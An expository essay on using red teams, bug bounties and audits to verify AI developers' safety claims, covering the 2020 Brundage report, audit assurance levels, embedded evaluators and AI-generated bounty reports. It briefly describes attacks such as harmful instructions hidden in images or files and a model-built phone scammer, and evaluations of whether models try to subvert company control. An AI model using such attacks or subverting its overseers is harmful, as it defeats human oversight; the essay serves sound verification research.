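# Security bug bounties and red teams as models for verifying AI developers' claims

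## What the 2020 report proposed and what it means to verify a claim

Software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws in a product. Armies and security departments keep red teams, which attack their own side's plans and systems to find weak points before an enemy does. In April 2020 Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, and 58 coauthors proposed that AI developers adapt both practices, so that people outside a company would have some way to check its claims about its systems. Several AI companies now do both. The strength of the resulting evidence depends first on what the company claimed.

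### From "our model is safe" to a claim someone can test

Suppose a developer announces that its model is safe. An outsider cannot check this claim because it doesn't specify which version it covers, and a large developer runs many at once. It also doesn't specify which harms the company has in mind or how hard a person may push the model before a harmful answer counts as the company's failure. If a tester gets the model to write malware, the company can reply that no ordinary customer would have typed such a prompt, or that its definition of safe allows one bad answer in a million. Because no test result could contradict the claim, a favorable result does little to support it.

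A testable version might read: "Version 4.1 of the model, reached through the public interface with its filters on, will give working code for at most five of these 500 malware requests, even if the tester tries twenty wordings of each." This claim specifies a system version, a failure (working malware), a set of conditions and a threshold. Working code for six of the requests would refute it. The tester still needs the list of requests, an agreed rule for what counts as working, and access to that exact version.

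Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, call a claim verifiable if it is falsifiable and if evidence and arguments can bear on how likely it is to be true. This sense is looser than the one used in formal verification, which aims to prove mathematically that a technical property holds under stated assumptions. They say that claims about AI development are often too vague to assess with the information that companies make public. One of their examples of what a developer might promise, "Broadly, we will act in a way that aligns with society's interests", would be hard to test with a bounty.

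The 2020 report also borrowed a scheme called Claims, Arguments and Evidence, which engineers in aviation, nuclear power and defence use to lay out such claims. In the malware example, the evidence would be a log of up to 10,000 prompts and the model's answers. The argument connects the log to the claim, and little argument is needed here because the claim covers only those 500 requests. If the company wants to claim that criminals in general will get no useful malware from the model, it has to show that the 500 requests resemble what criminals would ask and that trying twenty wordings resembles the effort they would make, which is much harder to establish than the count.

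The rewritten claim is therefore much narrower than the original. Brundage and colleagues admit in their conclusion that narrow properties are easier to verify, but that general ones tend to matter more to society.

### Who does the testing, who pays and who sees the result

A red team is a group that an organisation appoints to find flaws in a plan, an organisation or a system by taking an attacker's view. The developer pays the team's members, whether staff or contractors, receives their findings and decides how much to publish.

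A bug bounty is a standing offer or contest that pays outsiders for reporting specified kinds of flaws. The developer pays only for the findings it accepts, and it normally reads them before anyone else does.

In a third-party audit, an independent body uses a structured process to check whether conduct or a system matches a claim or a standard. The audited company, a government or an insurer may pay for the audit. The auditor can give the company a full report and the public a shorter one.

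### The workshop and the ten mechanisms

By 2020 more than 80 organisations had published principles for ethical AI. The principles were not binding, and outsiders could rarely tell whether a company followed them. Brundage and colleagues made a comparison with flying, where passengers trust an aircraft maker mainly because of the laws, norms and institutions around it rather than its publicity about safety.

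The project took shape at a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, with 35 participants from universities, industry labs and civil society groups. It first addressed trust in AI development generally. During the writing, the authors narrowed the subject to verifiable claims, partly in response to reviewers and to stay within their expertise. Many of them worked for companies whose claims were at issue, including OpenAI and Google, so they knew how labs operate and perhaps also preferred mechanisms that labs would accept.

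"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" recommended ten mechanisms. The institutional ones are third-party audits, red team exercises, bias and safety bounties, and the sharing of AI incidents. The software ones are audit trails, research on interpretability (how a model arrives at its outputs), and privacy-preserving machine learning. The hardware ones are secure hardware, precise measurement of computing power, and public funding for academics' computing.

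The 2020 report proposed red teams because developers struggle with "unknown unknowns", the limitations and risks that nobody at the company has thought of and that a malicious user might exploit. It proposed bounties because people outside a company had too little incentive to look for bias and safety flaws in its systems, and no formal process for reporting what they found.

### The reasoning on red teams

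Brundage and colleagues say that knowing a lab has a red team can make its safety and security claims more credible, but only to the extent that effective methods exist and the lab demonstrably uses them. In 2020 both conditions were in doubt, because best practices were at an early stage and few AI developers had experts in threat modelling (working out who might attack a system, and how) or adversarial machine learning (the study of inputs designed to make a model fail). A careless company can appoint a red team as easily as a careful one, so the team's existence hardly helps an outsider tell them apart. A record of what the team attacked, for how long, and what the company changed afterwards would help much more.

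The 2020 report proposed a professional community that would span companies and focus on a well-defined area of AI. Companies would keep their in-house teams, because systems differ and insiders know their own. But people who had worked on several companies' systems would recognise attacks that work on all of them, and small firms could share the cost of a team that none could afford alone. News of security incidents would also spread faster. Computer security already had a similar shared resource in MITRE's ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. AI developers had also shared some information about the risks of language models in 2019.

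Two practical questions remained open: how broad the community's scope should be, and what would happen to trade secrets. The questions are connected because companies in some fields, such as self-driving cars, would all benefit from pooling their findings but compete so fiercely that each has a reason to withhold its own.

The report mentions a further danger only in a footnote, but it deserves more attention. If red teamers everywhere learn the same methods, they may miss the same flaws and give everyone a false sense of security. If ten companies test their systems with the same library of attacks and all pass, an outsider may count ten confirmations, but an attack missing from the library could still succeed at all ten.

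### The reasoning on bounties

Brundage and colleagues proposed bias bounties, which pay people for showing that an AI system treats groups of people unfairly, and safety bounties, which pay for showing that someone can make a system cause or assist harm. Until then, it was mostly journalists, campaigners and academics who found such faults. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, had uncovered racial bias in an algorithm that affected millions of patients. Users without access to a company went to the press or social media. A paid channel might bring their reports directly to the developer. Companies had already paid many millions of dollars for reports of software bugs, which was some evidence that this could work.

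Whoever sets up such a programme has six issues to settle:

- how much to pay for flaws of different scale and severity;
- how to solicit submissions and evaluate them;
- how to disclose the flaws in good time;
- what interface people should use to report bias and safety problems in a deployed system;
- how to handle the reported bugs and deploy fixes;
- how to avoid perverse incentives, such as drawing talented people into work on a badly specified bounty.

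Disclosure is the first issue to look at when checking a developer's claim, because a company can advertise a bounty publicly and still keep every submission private. According to the 2020 report, a bounty programme provides little assurance without explicit policies for handling submissions in a timely and legitimate way.

The fifth issue is harder in AI than in ordinary software, where a programmer can usually patch the faulty lines. A bias that a model has picked up from its training data may have no ready fix. Brundage and colleagues thought that a bounty might still pay for such a finding, because users benefit from accurate documentation and developers often do not claim that their systems are fully robust. They wanted more care when a flawed model is already in widely used products. The argument for paying is stronger if the purpose is verification, because a flaw refutes a claim equally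 well whether or not anyone can fix it.

The 2020 report acknowledged that the analogy with computer security is imperfect, and that bias may need different treatment from safety flaws because the causes and remedies differ. Security researchers had developed norms, though not a full consensus, for handling newly found vulnerabilities. A common one gives the vendor a fixed period to respond before the finder goes public. AI had no comparable norms. The report also cautioned that the community of bounty hunters might be too small to provide strong assurance. If a bounty turns up few flaws, an outsider can treat that as evidence about the system only if enough capable people were looking.

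Brundage and colleagues also did not think that verifiable claims would be enough to make developers behave responsibly. Someone has to demand that claims be checked, and consumers often choose convenience over the values they profess. Even after a check exposes a false claim, the people it harms may lack the power to force a correction, so Brundage and colleagues expected that regulation would also be needed.

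### From bounties to auditing

Twelve of the 2020 report's authors returned to the subject in the journal *Science* in December 2021, a few months after Twitter ran a bias bounty on its image-cropping algorithm. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) suggested that an independent third party could do the red-teaming, which would ease the worry that cooperation between rival companies breaks antitrust law. It added that bounties do not shift the burden from developers, who should put more resources into finding faults before release. It also said that people must be able to trust the auditors, and that a failed audit must have consequences.

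Brundage has since put most of his effort into audits. He left OpenAI in October 2024 and later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that launched in January 2026. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, he told Kahn (2026) that companies "kind of write their own rules" on outside testing. Kahn adds that the public has to trust what labs say about their tests, including those that outside red teams help run. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage cites the 2020 report as an early clue to the institute's purpose and argues that companies should not be left to judge their own safety and security.

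The 2020 report recommended only a task force to research options for audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors, with deep and secure access to non-public information, verify the leading developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. Auditors would use red-teaming as one of their methods, and bounties would also provide continuous scrutiny from a wider pool of people.

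The paper openly describes the limits of these methods. If testers break a system easily, its defences are weak against attackers of similar skill, but failing to break it does not show that the defences are strong, because a real attacker, such as a state, may put in more effort than any test can simulate. The worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do. Red-teaming also depends on the testers' skill and is often not rigorous, and outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks. Six years after the first report, Brundage and colleagues found that companies had still seldom made claims specific enough to verify.

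Their main objection is to drawing conclusions about a whole company from an examination of one part, a mistake they call "abstraction error". A red team may show that the flagship chatbot is well guarded while a riskier model runs inside the company with wider permissions. The company may relax a filter the week after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm once a developer gives it tools and a long task. Thieves who copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run it without the public product's safeguards. A bounty that accepts findings only on the public product cannot detect most of these problems. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the same shift, from judging individual models to judging the organisations behind them, in an April 2026 conversation titled *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*.

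How much of the gap an audit closes depends on its depth. The 2026 paper proposes four levels of depth, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | Example of what an auditor could conclude | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to the model, some internal information | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | $300,000 to $600,000 |
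| AAL-2 | Months; partial view of the model's workings, staff interviews | The company's own capability tests hold up when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years; full access to models and records | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size took place | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Several million dollars a year |

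The AAL-1 conclusion is a null result, meaning testers looked for a flaw and reported none. A red team could have written it. Auditors at that level take the company's word for most things. At AAL-2 and above, they base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

Audits have problems too. The paper gives the example of Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, giving the firm strong reasons to keep its client happy. AI systems are also evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Brundage is himself an advocate of auditing and has an institute devoted to it, AVERI, though it does not intend to sell audits as a business.

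The idea has nonetheless moved quickly into policy. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that AI labs have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. What those auditors can confirm will depend on their access. With a few weeks and the ability to query a model, they could confirm only the claims in the first row of the table.

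## Using a red team to test a developer's claim

For most of the history of red teams, the general or security chief who appointed one kept its findings secret. An AI developer that publicly cites a red team to convince outsiders of a claim is using the exercise for a new purpose. Several older episodes are relevant to whether that can work.

### War games and tiger teams

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a table-top war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The red players had to act as Soviet commanders would, so American planners faced an opponent who did not share their assumptions. *Red-Teaming for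 Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the US military's formal use of the term to the 1960s.

Computer security took up the idea with "tiger teams", specialists who tried to break into a system at its owner's request. The US Air Force was using such teams in the 1970s, although Majumdar and colleagues place them in the 1990s. The Air Force wanted to put people with different security clearances on one time-sharing computer, and needed to know whether a user could reach files above his clearance. Two of its officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, attacked Multics, an operating system whose designers had cared more about security than most. In *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), they reported ways past its protections through the hardware, software and operating procedures.

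Besides breaking in, they judged which uses Multics was secure enough for. They concluded that it was not yet secure enough for open use by people of all clearances, but that its design was much better than that of other systems of the time and it could serve a group in which everyone held at least a Secret clearance. They could make this distinction because the Air Force had given them a definite use to judge the system against.

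Schell became a leading critic of "penetrate and patch", in which a team breaks into a system, the owner fixes the hole, and people count this as progress. Each patch closes one way in but may open another, and a real attacker needs only one that the team missed. Karger and Schell wanted the security of the whole system to depend on a small kernel of code that people could check completely. Nobody yet knows how to do this for a large language model, which is partly why AI developers rely so heavily on attack tests.

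A red team can also win and have little influence on the verdict. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a war game that cost the US military about $250 million, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy force. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger to avoid interception, struck first with missiles and small boats, and sank sixteen warships in the simulation. The organisers refloated the fleet because thousands of troops still had live manoeuvres to carry out, but they then restricted what Van Riper's side could do, and he gave up his command in protest. He objected that a game run this way could not validate the military's new concepts. An AI developer could do something similar by tightening a filter halfway through a test and publishing only the later score.

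In 2003 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined why military red teams so often achieved little. Some did not take the job seriously. Others lost their independence to the bureaucracy, or were kept so far from decisions that they could be ignored. The board also warned that a team could lose its hosts' confidence by leaking its findings. But a team that keeps its findings secret to retain that confidence is of no use to people outside the organisation, which is a problem for anyone who wants red teams to inform the public.

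### An exercise that "is not an audit"

Wood and Duggan, quoted by Feffer and colleagues, held that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one will share less about possible vulnerabilities. For example, an engineer who suspects that a filter fails on requests in Welsh will tell a red team that is there to help. If the same team is going to publish a grade, her manager may prefer that she wait to see whether they find the flaw themselves. The system then gets a better score, but the test uncovers less about its flaws.

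Financial regulators have found a partial way around this. The Bank of England launched a scheme called CBEST in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. A bank hires one group of specialists to identify which criminals or states would plausibly attack it and how, then a second group to carry out such an attack on its live systems. Only a few of the bank's staff know about the test. Officials from the supervising authority follow it from the choice of targets to the repair plan, and under TIBER-EU they can refuse to recognise a test that departs from the rules. Since January 2025, an EU regulation has required the more important financial firms to undergo such tests, generally every three years.

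These tests have no pass mark, so the bank has less reason to hide its weak points. The detailed findings go to the bank and the authority, so an outsider with legal power sees nearly everything. Depositors have to trust the authority because they see almost nothing themselves. AI developers have a harder task, because they mostly ask the public to believe the results of tests that no authority oversaw.

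### Planning a test that an outsider can use

Feffer and colleagues wrote a set of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after a red-team exercise. They offered it as a starting point, but it works well as a procedure. The example here is the malware claim about version 4.1 from the previous section, which allows working code for at most five of 500 requests.

The organisers first specify the system the team will attack, recording its version, any fine-tuning, the guardrails in place and the stage of development. Outsiders can use the result only if the developer publishes these details and customers get the same system. Experts sometimes test a version without guardrails, which shows what the model can do but not how well the product is protected. Testing only the model can also miss flaws in the software around it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel,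 Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a video-processing service with an outdated non-AI component that could have let an attacker use a malicious video file to reach the service's internal resources.

The organisers next need to choose a threat model, and researchers differ widely on this. Some of the work that Feffer and colleagues reviewed assumes an attacker who can only type prompts, and some assumes one who can tamper with the training data. For the malware claim, the organisers should specify a customer with ordinary access and twenty tries, and explain that choice. A team told to look for any harmful behaviour is more likely to find problems the company didn't expect, but its findings don't give an outsider a count to compare with a threshold.

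The red team needs a success criterion before it sends the first prompt. For malware, the team can run the code on an isolated machine and see whether it works. For many other harms, judging success is a matter of opinion. Of 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues classified, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone would call a failure, such as leaking private data. If the claim concerns a disputed harm, the developer should publish the rules that graders followed, and preferably how often two graders disagreed. The criterion must also specify how many times to repeat each prompt, since a model may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt fifty times and labelled the pictures by hand.

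Feffer and colleagues point out that an internal red team may never recommend blocking a release, because its employer wants to ship, while outsiders may recommend it but lack the power to enforce it. They suggest mixing the two and adding some way to hold the company to account. A reader of the results needs to know who chose the team members, who paid them and what they were expert in. Expertise matters for grading the model's answers as well as for attacking it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models could reliably spot hate speech in another model's answers, but the researchers needed human specialists to assess answers about medicine and cybersecurity.

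The more access and time a red team has, the more its failure to break the system supports the developer's claim. One question in the question bank is whether the team's resources realistically match the adversary's. The organisers should therefore log the hours, computing power, tools and number of attempts, and publish the totals. These figures reveal little to attackers, but none of the companies that Feffer and colleagues studied gave the full cost of its exercise.

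Feffer and colleagues would have the organisers of a red-team exercise report at least the resources they used, whether the exercise met the goals set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings, and what other evaluations exist. They also ask for a list of the important risks that the team knowingly left untested. Without this list, an outsider would assume that a report that doesn't mention voice input, for example, still covers it. If the developer withholds an attack because criminals could copy it, the report can still give the kind of attack and the number of successes.

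The last step is to fix what the team found and test again. Developers often leave this part vague. Feffer and colleagues recount a case in which researchers told OpenAI that they could make ChatGPT reveal training data. OpenAI changed the system and its terms of use only after the researchers published their findings 90 days later. A proper retest repeats the old attacks and then gives the team time to invent new ones, since a patch may block little beyond the exact wording the team reported. The fixed system is also a new version, so the developer has to repeat the count if it wants to make its malware claim about version 4.2.

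### Six early exercises and a public contest

Few of the early AI red teams met this standard. Feffer and colleagues examined six that companies and organisers had publicly described and found no agreed way of reporting them. Only half had released specific examples of the harmful output.

| Target | Attackers | Harmful output made public |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers | Full set of 38,961 attacks |
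| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Hand-picked experts | Some examples |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | Other language models | Some examples |
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | Experts | None |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | Experts on national security risks | None |
| Several companies' models (DEF CON) | Conference visitors | None |

The choice of attackers shaped the findings. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had roughly 30 to 50 minutes for a task, and they focused on areas where harmful answers were easy to get. Some kept returning to the same kind of risk. A flaw that takes a week to exploit could have gone unexamined. Experts had more freedom, and two of the companies reported six or seven months of red-teaming before release. Each of the six exercises found some problematic behaviour that more systematic tests had apparently missed, but none led a company to withhold its model.

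The DEF CON exercise, held at a hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, was the largest public AI red team up to that time. Visitors each had 50 minutes with chatbots from eight companies, without knowing which company had made each one, and chose from 21 challenges, such as extracting a hidden credit card number. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that helped run the event, counted 2,244 participants and more than 17,000 conversations, of which about 15.5% ended in a successful attack.

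That percentage pools eight models and 21 tasks of very different difficulty, and visitors chose which tasks to try, so it cannot support a claim about how often any one model fails. If more visitors had picked easy tasks, the percentage would have risen without any change in the models. It does refute a claim that members of the public could not make the chatbots on show misbehave in under an hour.

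### The charge of "security theater"

By 2023 red-teaming had become official US policy. President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned it eight times but, as Feffer and colleagues complain, did not specify what flaws a team should look for, who should take part or what should happen to the findings. They argue that when companies and officials offer red-teaming as the answer to every worry about AI, it comes close to "security theater," meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. A company can announce that it red-teamed a model without disclosing the flaws it found or the fixes it made. Feffer and colleagues do not think the exercises are worthless. They admit that companies may do good work in private, and their own evidence covers only what companies chose to disclose.

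In 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft took up some of this scepticism, drawing on more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. They see red-teaming as a way to discover harms that nobody has measured yet, and leave comparing models on fixed questions to benchmarks. In one operation, they connected a language model to speech software to build an automated telephone scammer, a danger that no standard test covered. In another, a model that usually refused illegal requests in text often complied when the same instructions were written on an image. They report that attacks this simple often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and that real criminals prefer them.

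Bullwinkel and colleagues also accept Schell's old point that patching never ends. They argue that no amount of testing can guarantee safety, so the aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker, through repeated rounds of breaking and fixing. This is a good defence of red-teaming as engineering, and the telephone scammer case is hard to dismiss as security theatre. But the work is much less useful to someone outside Microsoft, because the five case studies mostly leave the products unnamed and don't show how many of the hundred products shipped with known flaws. The paper lists as an open question how red teams might standardise their practices to communicate their findings clearly.

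Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teams are too narrow for a different reason. They want the exercise to begin before anyone builds the system, with questions such as whether the problem needs AI. They would include lawyers, managers and specialists in the field where people will use it, and would assign no blame, so that staff talk openly about their mistakes. A company would probably learn more this way than from a thousand extra jailbreak attempts. But discussions of bad assumptions produce nothing an outsider can count, and staff would be less open if they expected the minutes to reach the press.

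### Evaluators inside the companies

Since early 2026, several developers have tried letting outsiders see internal material and publish their own conclusions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this access. Outside testers used to receive a model's final version shortly before release, but a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before then. Much of the risk also depends on the company's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testers cannot examine those controls by chatting with the model.

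In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot, in which the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them with the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR's team had started. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

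What an outsider can learn from these arrangements depends heavily on who sets the scope. According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) and may set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. METR and OpenAI had recently worked together on a stress test of OpenAI's monitoring, and they have preliminarily agreed on another. Transluce has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and also approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least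 see how OpenAI limited the review.

Apollo Research's assignment comes closest to testing a stated claim. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's control. One of OpenAI's four claims on the matter is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would refute this claim. But Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verification is ahead of the science, because companies seldom make standardised statements about risk that others could cleanly confirm or disprove.

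Both companies keep some power to redact. Anthropic can require the removal of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to cut confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research may report the refusal, which gives readers some idea of how much evidence is missing.

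Transluce also may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, but the public will not learn about the worst problem if it is in an unreleased model.

OpenAI appears to have more say than Anthropic over when assessors publish. Its protocols provide for "responsible disclosure periods", and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is customary in software security and can protect users, but the published report may describe a system that the company has already changed. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions.

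Critics doubt that access granted at a developer's discretion can amount to oversight. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because Anthropic can revoke its role at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges adds that METR's staff have social ties to AI companies, as METR discloses, and share a research centre with some of those companies' employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but safety researchers say in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the company's programme falls far short of that. Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

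METR has since disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information from the review, and METR was allowed to disclose whether its findings depended on what Anthropic removed. The review is some evidence that METR will contradict its host, but it does not answer the objection about revocation, which would matter most if METR found something Anthropic badly wanted to keep quiet.

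## Running a bounty: software bugs and Twitter's bias contest

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the evaluators who now work inside the two companies. A company that opens a public bounty largely gives up that choice, because it lets strangers report flaws too, but it still sets the rules. Software companies have been developing such rules for thirty years, and Twitter tried them on an AI system in 2021.

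### From Netscape to the Pentagon

In October 1995 Netscape offered cash to people who found serious security bugs in a test version of its web browser, and merchandise for lesser ones. Few companies followed at first. Google began paying for flaws in its Chrome browser and its websites in 2010. Microsoft had long refused to buy bug reports, but in June 2013 it offered up to $100,000 for a new way around Windows' built-in defences. By then HackerOne and Bugcrowd had set up platforms that run bounties for other organisations. In August 2022 Google extended its programme to the open-source software it publishes, paying $100 to $31,337 a flaw (Paganini, 2022, *A new Google bug bounty program now covers Open Source projects*). In 2025 it paid a record $17.1 million across its programmes, according to SecurityWeek.

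In spring 2016, the US Department of Defense ran a bounty called Hack the Pentagon on HackerOne. It lasted just over three weeks and covered a few of the department's public websites. By the official count, more than 1,400 people registered and over 250 sent at least one report. The department accepted 138 flaws as genuine, new and eligible for payment. The program cost about $150,000, roughly half of it in rewards. Defense Secretary Ash Carter said a security audit by an outside firm would have cost more than $1 million.

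Carter's comparison makes sense for a department that wants to find flaws cheaply. But an outsider who wants to know whether the websites are secure would learn different things from the two exercises. An audit firm can record what it examined, including the parts where it found nothing. In the bounty, over 1,100 of the registered hackers sent no report, and the official numbers don't cover where they looked or whether they looked at all.

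### One report from submission to disclosure

Suppose a researcher finds that a specially written web request lets her read other people's private files on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. She files a report through HackerOne. GitHub asks for a short summary, steps to reproduce the problem and a statement of what an attacker could achieve. She must also include a working demonstration.

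GitHub's staff then triage the report, checking that the demonstration works, that the flaw is in scope and that nobody reported it earlier, since bounties generally pay only the first finder. Deciding what is in scope takes some judgement, even in security. If a user asks an AI tool to analyse a malicious file and instructions hidden in the file hijack the tool, another company might count this as a flaw in its own defences, but GitHub generally doesn't, because the user chose to trust the file.

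The private-files flaw is an easier case. If GitHub rates it as high severity, the researcher earns $5,000 at the public rate, and GitHub has to fix the flaw.

Curl, a free data-transfer program with perhaps thirty billion installations, is a clear example of the work behind a fix. In *The pressure*, a post on daniel.haxx.se, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes how he handles a report. He verifies the claim, assesses its importance, writes a patch and works out when the bug entered the code. He then writes an advisory explaining the flaw to users, and the project gives the flaw a number in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

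Stenberg also wants every report, including invalid ones, made public once the team has dealt with it. This helps outsiders a lot, because a list of confirmed flaws doesn't show how many people tried and failed. Curl's bounty paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities from April 2019 to January 2026, according to daniel.haxx.se. In the earlier years, more than 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities.

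### The flood of AI-generated reports

In 2025 that share fell below 5%. A chatbot could produce a convincing report of a flaw that did not exist, and curl's small security team sometimes took a long time to disprove it. Stenberg added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but according to LWN, people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

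The junk reports largely disappeared, but curl then received a growing number of better ones. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), also on daniel.haxx.se, dates this change to March. Before the middle of the year, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that AI-assisted reports are now typically accurate but much too wordy. Since late October, the project has asked people to file low- and medium-severity reports in public so that others can help assess them. Stenberg (2026) describes this in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* as part of a survival strategy for overloaded maintainers.

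Google's experience seems to have been the opposite. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products. Google cited a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", in a statement quoted in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). It still accepts reports about how it builds and distributes the software, and promises an update in the first quarter of 2027. A separate bounty covers flaws in open-source projects closely linked to its AI products, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026).

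The two accounts may be closer than they look. Rudra (2026), in *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program*, recounts that Google's engineers complained in March about invented flaws and also about reports of genuine coding errors that hardly affected security. In November curl received 45 findings from an Anthropic scanning programme. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, counted five as confirmed vulnerabilities so far and almost all the rest as ordinary bugs. So a report can be right about the code and still be invalid under a bounty's rules. The accounts may also differ partly because curl no longer gives anyone a financial reason to send junk.

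GitHub kept its bounty open but moved the best rewards to an invitation-only tier. GitHub (2026) announced these rates for reports made from 27 July:

| Severity | Public programme | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Before GitHub cut its public payouts, anyone who found a critical flaw earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Newcomers can now submit up to four reports while they establish a record, and one critical or two high-severity findings can qualify them for the invited tier. GitHub sends merchandise for findings that lead to a fix but pose no significant risk, much as Netscape did in 1995.

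Other programmes have cut back too. Apple has capped the number of reports a researcher can have open (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). The Apache Software Foundation announced in *huntr.com discontinued* that it will no longer take reports from one bounty platform because their volume "exploded" while their quality "imploded".

Changes to a bounty's rules and rewards make a lack of reports harder to interpret. If GitHub receives fewer public reports next year, its code may have improved, or the lower rewards may have driven people away. A fall in reports to Google's open-source programme after October would not be evidence about its products, because the programme no longer accepts reports of product flaws. Anyone who cites a lack of findings as evidence should state the bounty's rules at the time.

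### Twitter's image-cropping contest

Twitter used to crop large photos for its timeline with a saliency model, which predicts the part of a picture people will look at first. In autumn 2020 users began testing it with tall images that had a white face at one end and a Black face at the other. In the best-known test, the preview showed Senator Mitch McConnell and left out Barack Obama, even after the user swapped their positions. Twitter replied that its tests before release had found no evidence of racial or gender bias.

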